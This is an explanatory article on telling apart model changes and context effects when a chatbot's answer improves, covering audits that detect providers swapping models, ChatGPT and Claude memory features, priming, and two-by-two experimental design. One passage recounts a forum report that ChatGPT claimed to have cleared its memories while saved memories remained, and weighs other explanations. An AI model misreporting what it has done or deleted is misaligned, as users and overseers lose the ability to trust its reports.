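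An honest provider could also raise the scores by using a different temperature, but that would affect the whole batch. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The researchers set the threshold for this count by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and allowing for the worst of them. In one setting with short answers, the test raises an alarm if more than seven of the 200 answers score above 3.

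An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and uses two to eight minutes of graphics processor time. Across 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

The test did worst in the setting closest to the manager's situation, where an older model of the same size and family stands in for a newer one. With 200 short answers, it detected a 10% share of Qwen3.6-27B among answers from Qwen3.8-27B only 33% of the time. With longer answers, it detected that share 69% of the time when one company supplied the older model, but almost never when the answers came from the developer's own platform. Increasing the share to 25% raised that detection rate only to 7%. Successive models can evidently write so similarly that the test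 cannot separate them, yet they could still interpret a particular word differently by default.

### When changed context looks like a changed model

A tester who detects a difference still has to work out its cause. Most detectors look at text, which a system prompt can alter without changing the weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often this makes a test wrongly indicate that a provider has switched models.

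In one experiment, five open-weight models were given each of three system prompts in turn: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer service instructions. The weights stayed the same, so any report of a different model was a mistake. MET made this mistake in 10 of the 15 cases (67%), including three of the five where the system prompt was only a space. A rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which checks how highly the claimed model ranks the tokens in an answer, was wrong in eight cases (53%).

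Their own test, AgentProv, was wrong once, an error rate of 7%. It examines which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well. For example, the model might be asked to schedule a meeting and offered three calendar tools with different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools, which seem to depend more on training than on the surrounding text. The test repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times, which costs less than $1 per endpoint, and compares how often the model picks each tool. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 models.

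The 7% is uncertain, because one error in 15 is compatible with a true rate of around 30%. The five models were also very small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Other results point the same way, however. API-TAIL allows for a default system prompt when it sets its threshold, but Mei and colleagues found that it still flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. That endpoint openly adds its own system prompt.

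An alarm caused by a new system prompt is false if the tester wants to know whether the weights are the same, but correct if the tester wants to know whether users still get the same served system. The manager needs to know both, because a new system prompt might have given her the better answer, and she would then be wrong to credit the newer weights.

Because AgentProv resists the influence of system prompts, it can miss changes made through them. A hidden instruction to interpret "senior" as length of service could raise her reading rate to nearly 100% without affecting which calendar tool the model prefers. AgentProv would probably report no change, which would be correct about the weights. It is also poor at detecting when only some requests are routed to another model. It missed the substitution when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-5.4.

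Counting tokens is a simpler check that can sometimes reveal hidden text. APIs often report the prompt's token count, and a tester who knows the model's official format can calculate what it should be. If the provider reports 25 more tokens than she expects, it has probably added something. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, Wang and colleagues found that 44% departed from the official format, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt. They then applied three tests to nine endpoints, five of which reported extra tokens. MET flagged all five, and AgentProv flagged only the one with the largest surplus. That pattern fits added text better than replaced weights, but nobody outside the providers knows which models were running.

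### From a detected change to the manager's question

A researcher also can't tell from an alarm whether the change affects her question. The most sensitive tests can often detect a single step of extra training, which would rarely alter how the model reads an ordinary word, while a new sentence in the system prompt might alter that reading completely. The probes measure how much the outputs differ for the letter "x" or a choice between calendars, and there is no known way to convert that difference into how often the model chooses a particular reading.

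If she uses an API, she can use her own question as one of the probes. Suppose she runs it 93 times on a dated snapshot in June, then in October runs it 93 times on the same snapshot and 93 times on the newer model, always in fresh sessions with the same system prompt. If the older snapshot scores 50% in June and 70% in October, whatever the provider serves under that name has probably changed. Comparing the June result with the newer model's October result would then attribute to the newer model an improvement that the older one now shares.

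She needs to compare the two models in October. She should alternate between them throughout the day so that a fault or a busy period affects both sets of runs. She should also record the full name of each snapshot, the reasoning effort, the tools available and the number of prompt tokens the API reports. If the provider later announces that it repaired a bug or changed a filter that afternoon, she can see which runs came before the change and repeat the others.

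## How earlier text and stored memory reach a later run

The manager's talk of long-service awards could improve the October answer only if something from it was in the context or the provider had used it to train the newer model. Pictures and files also count as context, because the software converts them into a form the model can process along with the words.

For carry-over to happen, the service has to store information from the earlier exchange, select it for the later run and insert it into the context. If any of these steps fails, the awards discussion has no effect, however clearly the manager remembers it. Let *q* be the probability that all three succeed. The rate she observes is then a weighted average:

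*q* × R(*m*, with the awards talk) + (1 − *q*) × R(*m*, without it)

Suppose the rate is 80% with the awards talk and 20% without it, and the service inserts the talk in half of her runs. She will observe a rate of 50%, 30 points above the rate without the talk, although the full context effect is 60 points. The differences between her runs will also look like sampling variance, even though part of the variation comes from context changes she can't see.

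### The routes into the context

| Route | What the later run receives | How the awards talk could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns in the same thread | The earlier messages and answers | She asks her question in the old awards thread |
| Conversation state kept by an API | The same turns, which the provider adds | Her software links the request to the earlier one |
| Saved memories | Short notes about the user | "Organises long-service awards" |
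| Summary of past chats | A condensed account that changes over time | A line about her interest in loyal staff |
| Custom instructions | Standing text that the user wrote | "By senior I mean length of service" |
| Project files | Documents attached to a group of chats | The rules of the awards scheme |
| Retrieval tools | Extracts from past chats, files or email | A search for "senior employees" finds an awards memo |

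In an ordinary thread, the software resends the earlier turns with every new message. Linked API requests have the same effect, which can spoil an experiment without any sign. If a test script links each request to the previous one, 93 supposedly independent runs become one long conversation in which the model's input includes its earlier answers.

In retrieval, the service searches a collection of stored documents or chats for passages related to the question and adds only the best matches to the context. A small change in the question, or a new document in the collection, can therefore change which passages it adds.

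Stored information can also move between companies. Users can export what another company's chatbot has stored about them, using a prompt from Anthropic, and import the result into Claude. Willison (2026), in *llm-memory*, reproduces the prompt, which covers the user's instructions, projects and past corrections. If the manager had corrected one company's chatbot in June and imported that correction when she switched to another company's in October, she would have changed the model and the context together.

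### Why prompt caching adds no information

Many providers use prompt caching to avoid repeating calculations. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt followed by the staff records, the server can reuse the intermediate results from the first request for the second. In a standard language model, the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so processing the same opening again would give the same results, apart from small rounding differences.

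The server can reuse these results only if the new request already contains the matching text. If the October context doesn't include the awards discussion, a cached copy of that discussion can't affect the answer. Caching makes answers cheaper and faster to produce, but it gives the model no information beyond what is already in the context.

Some software instead stores answers and returns the old one when it receives the same prompt. A returned answer isn't a new run, so a tester has to switch this feature off to avoid counting one answer many times.

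### What ChatGPT stores and uses

ChatGPT's memory has changed several times since OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced it. The first version saved separate notes, for example that a user owned a coffee shop. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT also refer to all of a user's past conversations, starting with Plus and Pro users. Free users got a lighter version from 3 June. If a Plus user with memory turned on repeated a prompt in March and May 2025, the model could therefore have received different contexts even if the user hadn't changed any settings.

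According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The available sources depend on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT searches the chat history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. It can also use remembered details to word a web search, so a memory may affect the search results as well as the answer.

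In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to work out where an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood was taken. He then realised that his past chats had already revealed that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, and had to restart the experiment. On another occasion, he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, and ChatGPT added a Half Moon Bay sign that he had not requested.

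In 2024, Willison wrote that every new chat started without anything from earlier ones. That stopped being true of ChatGPT in 2025. Johann Rehberger, whose investigation Willison cites, concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat. Shlok Khemani, whose notes Willison also quotes, found that the record of recent conversations contained the user's messages but not the chatbot's answers. The list of department heads from June would therefore not have reached a later chat through this record, but the manager's complaint about it could have.

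### What Claude stores and searches

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two separate features. The first, available on paid plans, lets Claude search past chats and bring relevant passages into the current one. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a visible record that the model used an outside function, and the answer links to the chats it drew on. The second, memory, saves information by topic as the user chats and carries it into new conversations. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, including free ones.

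The manager could look for a tool call to see whether Claude had searched her old chats. Even without one, the awards discussion could have reached Claude through its memory. ChatGPT sometimes lists its sources below an answer, but OpenAI warns that this list may not show everything that shaped the response.

Claude's memory rules have changed too. In a version of its help page from before 9 September 2026, Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. Now a chat in a project uses the user's general memory as well as the project's, unless the user turns off "Use account memory" for that project. Someone who set up a project in the summer to isolate a test could find general memories reaching it in October.

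### How to get a fresh session

To compare models without carry-over, the manager needs the following settings for every run:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh chat | Start a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" | Start a new chat outside any project and turn off "Memory" in the "+" menu |
| When to choose | Before the conversation starts | Before sending the first message |
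| Whole account | Turn off Memory and clear custom instructions | Pause memory and turn off "Search and reference chats" |

On ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins unless the user selects "Unpersonalized". OpenAI said in 2024 that temporary chats would not use memory, so older advice to rely on them is out of date. Some accounts have separate switches for saved memories and chat history. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history", but turning off chat history leaves saved memories on.

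On Claude, the manager can turn off the "Memory" switch when starting a chat, and Anthropic specifies that the chat then neither uses memory nor searches past chats. If memory is already off for the whole account, this switch disappears, and the manager also has to turn off "Search and reference chats" in the settings. Anthropic also offers incognito chats, which it does not save to the chat history or to memory. This keeps the test from affecting later chats, but the manager mainly needs to keep earlier chats from affecting the test, so the "Memory" switch is the clearer choice.

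She also has to leave out standing instructions, project files and connected apps. Deleting the awards conversation is not enough, because both companies keep saved memories separately from the chats that produced them. OpenAI adds that deletions may not take effect immediately. It also makes an exception for safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, which should not matter for a question about staff.

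Her test runs can affect later ones too. A Claude chat with memory off stays in the chat history, so Claude can find it by searching from an ordinary chat. If she runs 20 fresh tests and then asks the question in an ordinary chat, some of the test answers could end up in that chat's context.

An API gives her more control. She can send only the question, the staff records and a fixed system prompt, with no earlier messages, no link to a stored conversation and no search tools. She can also save the exact request, which a chatbot user usually can't do.

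### A user who turned off only one kind of memory

Someone can easily mistake a partly personalised chat for a fresh one. In a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, d_el_ez described asking ChatGPT to delete its memories. ChatGPT responded that it had done so and listed no remaining memories. But when it gave 11 examples of things it might remember about a user, seven matched d_el_ez's saved memories, which were still on the settings page.

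Roger Dearnaley, a commenter who had worked on a similar feature at another company, pointed out that ChatGPT had two kinds of memory and asked whether d_el_ez had disabled both. d_el_ez tried again with chat history off but memory still on. ChatGPT again claimed to have no memories, but it mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech", which d_el_ez thought was too specific to be a generic example.

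That phrase could have come from the saved memories, since only one of the two switches was off, so the report gives no evidence that information can reach a chat when both are off. ChatGPT's output stating that it has no memories is also weak evidence, because the model can generate that sentence whether or not the context contains any.

The author, d_el_ez, also had doubts about the evidence. The match was imperfect, since climate tech was "not exactly my thing", and the test was hard to repeat cleanly. After d_el_ez turned memory off and on again, ChatGPT claimed to have no memories and acted as if it had none, even in new chats. d_el_ez suggested that a setting might have been slow to take effect or that the feature had a caching bug, but could not check without seeing the text the model received. The post's title alleges deception, while commenters suggested that a deletion had failed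 or that ChatGPT had invented a claim. None of these explanations requires information to reach the model outside its context.

### How prior expectations and clues combine

A clue in the context changes the answer most when the prompt leaves the meaning open. Kucharski, in *Introducing RoséBench* (2026), compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person combines a prior belief with new evidence. If a friend writes that someone gave them "an amazing rose", the reader weighs how often that friend talks about flowers and wine against the wording of the message. In terms of odds, the rule is:

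odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue would be if one meaning were intended instead of the other. Suppose the awards discussion is 16 times more probable from a manager who means length of service than from one who means something else. Odds of 1 to 4 then become 4 to 1, and a probability of 20% becomes 80%. The same clue has less effect if the intended reading was already likely:

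| Probability before the clue | Probability after the clue | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 60 |
| 50% | 94% | 44 |
| 95% | 99.7% | about 5 |

A language model doesn't necessarily make this calculation, but the pattern is a useful guide to what we should expect.

Kucharski tested models on 100 statements, 70 about roses and 30 about rosé wine, with the accent missing from "rosé". He asked each model five times how many were about the wine. GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were especially likely to count statements as being about wine, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an answer that was far too low in one run. Kucharski interprets these differences as signs of the models' prior expectations.

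He then varied the order of the clues. A second set contained 10 clear statements about flowers, followed by 60 ambiguous ones about flowers and 30 ambiguous ones about wine. In that order, many models correctly gave a total of about 30. The estimates were very different when he reversed the order, putting the clear flower statements last, and widely scattered when he randomized it. The statements were the same each time, so their order probably accounts for much of the change, though with only a few runs per model, some of it could be chance.

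The test measures totals, so it can't show how a model read each statement. A model could count ten flower statements as wine statements, miss ten wine statements and still answer 30. The clues were also all in a single prompt rather than an earlier conversation. But a model receives either one as preceding text, so a tester who keeps the same facts in the context should also keep them in the same order.

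### Changing the dialogue and nothing else

The clearest measurement of a context effect comes from *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026). They built 480 test cases in Japanese, each with a picture from a robot's viewpoint, an instruction from a person and an earlier dialogue between the two. The model has to draw a box around the object the person means. In one example, the person says "take that mug" when there are two mugs on the table.

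The researchers counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. This is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together. For 232 ambiguous instructions, they kept the picture and the final instruction fixed and gave Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that processes images and text, different versions of the dialogue:

| Dialogue supplied | Correct on ambiguous instructions (%) |
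|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 69.4 |
| Original plus irrelevant turns at the end | 67.2 |
| Original turns in random order | 64.7 |
| Last two turns only | 62.9 |
| Original turns in reverse order | 60.8 |
| First two turns only | 48.7 |
| None | 37.9 |
| Irrelevant dialogue of similar length | 37.9 |
| Neutral acknowledgements | 36.2 |

With the same model, the original dialogue raised accuracy by 31.5 points, while an irrelevant dialogue of similar length did not raise it at all. A longer context or the mere presence of a conversation therefore can't explain the gain. The prompt for runs with a dialogue also told the model to use the dialogue to resolve ambiguous references, an instruction missing from runs without one. If that instruction had caused the improvement, accuracy should have risen with the irrelevant dialogue as well.

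When the instruction was already clear, the dialogue had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 87.9% with the original dialogue and 87.5% without it. No other version changed accuracy by more than a few points. The odds calculation predicts this for a prompt that already makes one reading very likely.

The gain depended heavily on what the instruction left out. Japanese speakers often omit the object of a verb, so an instruction may be just "pass". Accuracy on these instructions rose from 24.2% to 84.5%. Accuracy on instructions with pronouns such as "it" rose from 21.3% to 63.9%. The gain was only 6.9 points when the picture contained several objects of the kind named, such as two mugs. The model probably had a fair chance of guessing correctly between two mugs, and even with a helpful dialogue it had to match the description to the picture.

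The researchers designed 118 of the 480 dialogues to leave the instruction unresolved, yet accuracy on those cases rose from 62% to 74% when the model received the dialogues. Cecchinato and colleagues suggest that these dialogues still contained useful details about objects and positions. A comparison history can also contain clues that its designer did not notice.

The 31.5-point improvement shows that relevant earlier text can produce a large gain without any change of model, but it is not an estimate for the manager's question. The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters, and most of the dialogues for ambiguous instructions contained the answer by design. "Senior" is also ambiguous because it has several meanings, which is different from a missing object or a pronoun.

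### What earlier turns can and cannot settle

Context may rule out some meanings and still leave more than one. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) tested this with short conversations about objects and animals, followed by a question such as "Why can it fly?" In 52 cases, only one of the things mentioned fitted the question, such as a helicopter mentioned alongside a drum. In another 227, two fitted, such as a helicopter and an owl.

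All five models scored above 90% on the first set in each of five languages. On the second, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it covered both possibilities, expressed uncertainty or asked what the user meant. GPT-4o scored 81% in English, while GPT-4o mini scored below 13% in every language. Both models had the same earlier turns, so that context alone didn't ensure that a model handled the remaining ambiguity well. Ellinger and Groh didn't test the models without the earlier turns, so their results don't measure how much the context affected the answers.

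They did find that adding the style instruction "Respond in simple language" made models much more likely to commit to an answer. On a subset of the second set, averaged over the five languages, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 62% to 22%. In the experiment this instruction was part of the question, but a user's custom instructions could contain the same request. The manager might get an answer based on one meaning of "senior", with no mention of the others, because she once asked for simpler language, although that preference has no bearing on what the word means.

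### Blurred cars and priming

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Memory Persistence within Conversation Threads with Multimodal LLMS*, describes an apparent improvement from an established thread. The tester took 30 pictures of cars and blurred all but one area of each, to imitate how human vision is sharpest at the centre. The tester first asked GPT-4o, "Do you see a car in this?", but decided this was too leading and switched to "What do you see in this image?"

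In the old thread, GPT-4o identified the car however strong the blur was. In a new thread it struggled, and it once described a staircase as a dessert. It had correctly reported a staircase with a car in the old thread. Claude 3.7 gave more cautious and consistent answers in both kinds of thread, even after the tester mentioned a car. The post includes no accuracy figures.

Priming explains most of this. In psychology, priming means that earlier exposure to something makes a related response more likely. The old thread still contained the word "car" from the leading question and GPT-4o's previous answers about cars, and the software sent all of this to the model with each new picture. A heavily blurred picture provides little evidence, so the earlier text, which the new thread lacked, could make "car" the most likely description. This effect, which the tester called "memory persistence",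 requires no memory outside the visible conversation.

The experiment also can't show that GPT-4o was better at telling whether a picture contained a car in the old thread. Every picture contained one, so a program that always answered "car" would have been right every time. A fairer test would include similar pictures without cars. If GPT-4o, in the old thread, reported a car in 90% of the pictures with one and 80% of the pictures without one, most of its success would come from a tendency to answer "car".

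The staircase is harder to explain by the word "car" alone. The old thread may have contained other details that helped, or the difference may have been chance, since the post describes only one such case. When the tester asked GPT-4o whether it was using earlier context, it first answered no, then yes after the tester pointed out the difference. Neither answer is good evidence, because the conversation so far shaped both. Repeating the test without the earlier turns is far more informative.

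### When earlier text makes the reading worse

The same mechanism can push the model towards the wrong meaning. If the manager had spent September discussing promotions to department head, that conversation would make the model more likely to read the term as job rank. Suppose such a conversation is 16 times more probable from someone who means job rank or age than from someone who means length of service. The rate at which the model reads the term as length of service would then fall from 20% to about 1.5%. A newer model might look worse than the older one only because her account had stored misleading conversations. An earlier wrong answer can also bias the model towards the wrong meaning when she retries in the same thread.

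Context can also mislead a model that treats a change of wording as a clue. In *Extrapolating from Five Words*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Gordon Seidoh Worley used Claude to estimate what people would understand from a very short phrase. Worley asked about "the problem of the criterion matters" and then, in the same chat, about a version with "important" in place of "matters". Claude described differences in nuance, and Worley concluded that the method was useful for comparing wordings.

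A commenter objected that real readers would see only the final phrase, while Claude had seen both and could contrast them. Worley replied that he had used a new chat for each question to avoid contamination. When the commenter pointed to a screenshot containing the words "if I instead say", Worley agreed that he had followed up in the same chat in that one case. He had based his conclusion about comparing wordings on that case. The objection is sound because "instead" invites the model to contrast the phrases, even if a reader of the second phrase alone would notice nothing special. The exchange doesn't measure how much the first phrase changed the answer.

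Suppose the manager first asks, "Which of our longest-serving employees performed best last year?" and then, in the same chat, asks the original question about senior employees. The first question might lead the model to interpret "senior" as length of service. But the model might also infer from the contrast in wording that she now means something else, such as job rank. To find out how the model interprets each wording by itself, she has to ask each question in its own fresh session.

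## Crossing model and context in one experiment

To find out whether the newer model or the awards discussion improved the answer, the manager can test each model with and without the discussion. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. She pastes the saved discussion into every run that should have it, so the result doesn't depend on whether a memory feature retrieves it. She keeps the question, staff records, system prompt and sampling settings the same throughout.

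With made-up reading rates, the four cells might look like this:

| | Without the awards talk | With the awards talk | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Newer model | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Model effect | 0.30 | 0.50 | |

Her June run belongs in the cell with 0.30 and her October run in the diagonally opposite cell with 0.90, a rise of 0.60.

### Dividing the gain between model and context

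The awards talk adds 0.10 for the older model and 0.30 for the newer one. The difference between these two context effects is the interaction:

[R(*newer*, *with*) − R(*newer*, *without*)] − [R(*older*, *with*) − R(*older*, *without*)] = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

The raw gain of 0.60 therefore consists of 0.30 from changing the model alone, 0.10 from adding the context alone, and 0.20 that appears only when she does both.

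How much of the improvement is credited to the model depends on which change she counts first. If she counts the model first, the new model raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.60 and the added context, the awards talk, raises it to 0.90, so each is credited with 0.30. If she counts the context first, it raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.40 and the new model raises it to 0.90, so the context is credited with 0.10 and the model with 0.50. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the whole interaction is credited to whichever change she counts second.

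Averaging the two orders gives the model 0.40 and the context 0.20. These are the Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint gain. With two factors, the rule splits the interaction equally. This is a reasonable convention if she has to report one number for each cause, but no change to her set-up would produce a gain of 0.40.

For a practical decision, one of the original differences is usually more useful. If she already has the awards talk in her account and is deciding whether to pay for the newer model, she would gain 0.50. A colleague with an empty account would gain 0.30 from the same upgrade. If the company wants to keep the older model and add background notes instead, it can expect a gain of only 0.10. She should report all four rates so that each reader can calculate the difference they need.

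### Why the same context may help one model more

The awards talk never defines "senior" as length of service, so it helps only if the model connects the talk with the question. A stronger model may make that connection more often.

The best evidence that models differ in this way comes from CL-bench, a benchmark that Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built to measure how well models learn from text in the context. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented material, altered existing material or used obscure sources, so models could hardly have learned it in training. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Without the contexts, it solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks.

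DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. Dou and colleagues tested only GPT-5.1 without the contexts, which added about 22.8 points to its score. DeepSeek's score without the contexts is unknown, but it can't be below zero, so the contexts added at most 13.2 points for DeepSeek. The interaction between model and context is therefore at least 9.6 points for these two models.

A later release does not necessarily use context better. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, so by the same reasoning the contexts added at least 4.7 points less for it than for its predecessor. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke rules stated explicitly in the material.

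They also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could contain more than one type. The share that overlooked something in the context ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 66% for Doubao 1.6, and this share tended to be lower for models that solved more tasks. At least 60% of every model's failed answers misapplied the context. The stronger models' advantage thus seems to come more from finding the relevant passage than from applying it correctly.

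These tasks are much harder than the manager's question. The input averages about 10,400 tokens, and an answer has to meet every requirement on a list that averages nearly 17 items. A few sentences about awards would be easier for a model to use, so we can't estimate the size of the interaction in her case from its size on CL-bench.

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, varied the amount of context given with an ambiguous word. Katz gave four Qwen2.5 models sentences about a computer virus, asked them to rate how technological the "virus" was from 1 to 9, and took the rating with the highest probability. For "The virus was detected", every model's rating was 1. When the sentence mentioned corrupted files and email attachments, the rating rose to 9 for the two models with 14 billion parameters and to 7 for the one with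 7 billion, but stayed at 1 for the one with 3 billion.

This looks like the interaction we would expect, but the smallest model also rated both an insect and a software bug 1 on every scale. It may have been unable to use the scales, in which case its ratings don't show how it interpreted "virus".

Context can also help a weaker model more. In another of Katz's tests, the models judged whether each of 100 statements expressed a causal relationship. A full explanation of causality raised the smallest model's accuracy from 44.7% to 68.0%, but raised that of the 14-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions only from 76.7% to 78.0%. The explanation presumably gave the larger model little new information. The smallest model's improved score was still only five points above the 63% it would have scored by answering "false" every time, because 63 of the statements were not causal.

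The direction of the interaction probably depends on what the context supplies. If the context explains something that the stronger model already learned in training, the weaker model has more to gain. But neither model's training could have covered what this manager has been working on, so the awards talk is new to both, and the model that is better at using it should gain more.

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, studied a kind of ambiguity that depends heavily on earlier conversation. "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or a guess about where Alex is. The researchers took 296 uses of "must" from recordings of mothers and young children at play, then tested seven models with and without up to five preceding utterances. They checked whether a model's internal representation of each "must" was closer to its average for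 obligations or for guesses. These are the results for the four models that process text from left to right, as chatbots do:

| Model | Parameters | Correct without context (%) | Correct with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 60 | 78 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 42 | 73 |
| Small GPT-2, trained on speech to children | 15 million | 74 | 73 |
| Small GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia | 15 million | 74 | 63 |

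Of the four models that don't use the words after "must", the two larger ones gained from the context and the two small ones did not. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia is more than 50 times as large as GPT-2 but gained less. GPT-2 also started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left it more room to improve. The three models that also use the words after "must" all gained, including two small ones. The test supports the general idea that model and context interact, but it doesn't help predict the size of that interaction in a chatbot, because all seven models are tiny by current standards and the test examines their internal representations instead of their answers.

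An interaction can also arise because a newer model does worse without context. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a model can learn to predict text either by storing regularities in its weights or by using evidence in the context, and training on more informative contexts can make it rely more on the context. It may then do worse when the context is missing. In the paper's experiments, performance on questions without supporting text rose at first and then fell as the context window used in training got longer. If the October model had been trained this way, it could have a lower rate than the June model in an empty session and a higher rate with the awards talk.

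### When the interaction depends on the scale

Percentages can show an interaction even when a clue is equally strong for both models. Suppose the awards talk multiplies the odds of the intended reading by four, whichever model receives it:

| | Without the talk | With the talk | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Newer model | 0.80 | 0.94 | 14 |

As in the earlier odds calculation, a higher starting rate leaves less room for gain, which is called a ceiling effect. On log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), both models gain log 4, so the interaction is zero. On percentages, the interaction is −16 points, which might make the newer model seem to use context badly.

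The same thing happens in reverse near zero. If the older model started at 0.05 and the newer one at 0.40, multiplying the odds by four would raise their probabilities to 0.17 and 0.73. The interaction would then be about 20 points, as large as in the manager's example, without the newer model using the clue any better.

Her example passes this check. The awards talk raises the older model's rate from 0.30 to 0.40, which multiplies its odds by about 1.56. Multiplying the newer model's odds by the same factor would raise its rate from 0.60 to 0.70, as would adding ten points. Its actual rate with the talk is 0.90, so there is an interaction on either scale. Katz's test of causal statements also passes the check, because the explanation multiplied the smallest model's odds of a correct answer by 2.6 and the larger one's by only 1.1.

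The choice of scale can greatly affect the results. In Messing's study of safety classification, switching to the log-odds scale raises the share of variance due to judges disagreeing over particular items from 44% to 87%. About 94% of the answers were safe, and that close to 100%, a small change in percentage is a large change in log-odds.

Percentages are better if the manager wants to know how many more good answers to expect, while log-odds are better if she wants to know whether the same clue counts for more with one model. She should choose the main scale before she sees the results and report all four rates either way. The choice wouldn't affect the conclusion if the context helped one model and harmed the other, because the two effects would have opposite signs on both scales. If the newer model scores above 95% without context in a pilot, she needs a harder question, because its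 rate has little room to rise.

### How many runs the interaction needs

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the sampling noise of all four cells. The number of runs per cell for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / *I*²

Here *I* is the interaction and the sum covers the four cells. For the manager's rates:

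*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.09) / 0.20² ≈ 153

She needs about 153 runs per cell, or 612 in total. She would need only 42 runs per cell to detect the model effect without the awards talk (0.30 against 0.60), according to the earlier formula for two conditions. Smaller interactions require many more runs. If the newer model reached 0.80 with the talk instead of 0.90, the interaction would be 0.10 and she would need 667 runs per cell.

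The 612 runs also estimate the averaged model and context effects well, because each estimate uses all four cells. The standard error is about 7 points for the interaction and half that for each averaged effect. If the observed rates matched the true ones, she would report, with margins of two standard errors, a model effect of 40 ± 7 points, a context effect of 20 ± 7, and an interaction of 20 ± 14.

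To claim that the context effects differ between the models, she has to test the difference between them (the interaction), because testing each model separately can mislead her. With 153 runs per cell, the newer model's gain of 30 points would almost certainly be statistically significant. The older model's gain of 10 points would be significant only about 45% of the time, and she would need 356 runs per cell to raise that to 80%. More often than not, she would therefore find a significant effect only in the newer model, and might wrongly conclude that the talk has no effect on the older one. Even if the true gains were equal, one result could be significant and the other not.

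### From one question to many ambiguous terms

Running one question many times can't show how the models handle ambiguous terms in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it allows for the choice of questions, so two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

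To estimate the general effect, the manager can write questions with many different ambiguous terms, give each its own relevant context, and run every question in all four cells. She then fits a mixed logistic model, which estimates average effects while allowing each term to differ from the average. For term *t*:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*M* + β₂*C* + β₃*MC* + *u*₀ₜ + *u*₁ₜ*M* + *u*₂ₜ*C* + *u*₃ₜ*MC*

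*M* is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one, and *C* is 1 with the relevant context and 0 without it. The product *MC* is therefore 1 only when the newer model has the context. The β coefficients, called fixed effects, describe a typical term:

- β₀ is the log-odds of a hit for the older model without the context.
- β₁ is the model effect without the context.
- β₂ is the context effect for the older model.
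- β₃ is the interaction.

If every term behaved like "senior" in the example, these would be −0.85, 1.25, 0.44 and 1.35. They add up to 2.20, the log-odds of 0.90.

The *u* values are random effects. They describe how far one term departs from the typical one, and the statistical model treats them as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. *u*₀ₜ is high if the older model usually gets the term right without help, and *u*₃ₜ is high if the newer model gains unusually much from the term's context. Leaving out *u*₃ₜ assumes that the interaction is the same for every term. If it isn't, the margin of error for β₃ will be too small.

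Variation between terms also increases the number of runs she needs. Suppose the average rates are those in the example, but the interaction has a standard deviation of 25 points across terms. On the percentage scale, she would need about 43 terms with five runs of each in every cell, or 860 runs. With one run of each term in every cell, she would need 166 terms but only 664 runs. As before, using more terms reduces the number of runs, but each new term needs a question, a context and a scoring rule.

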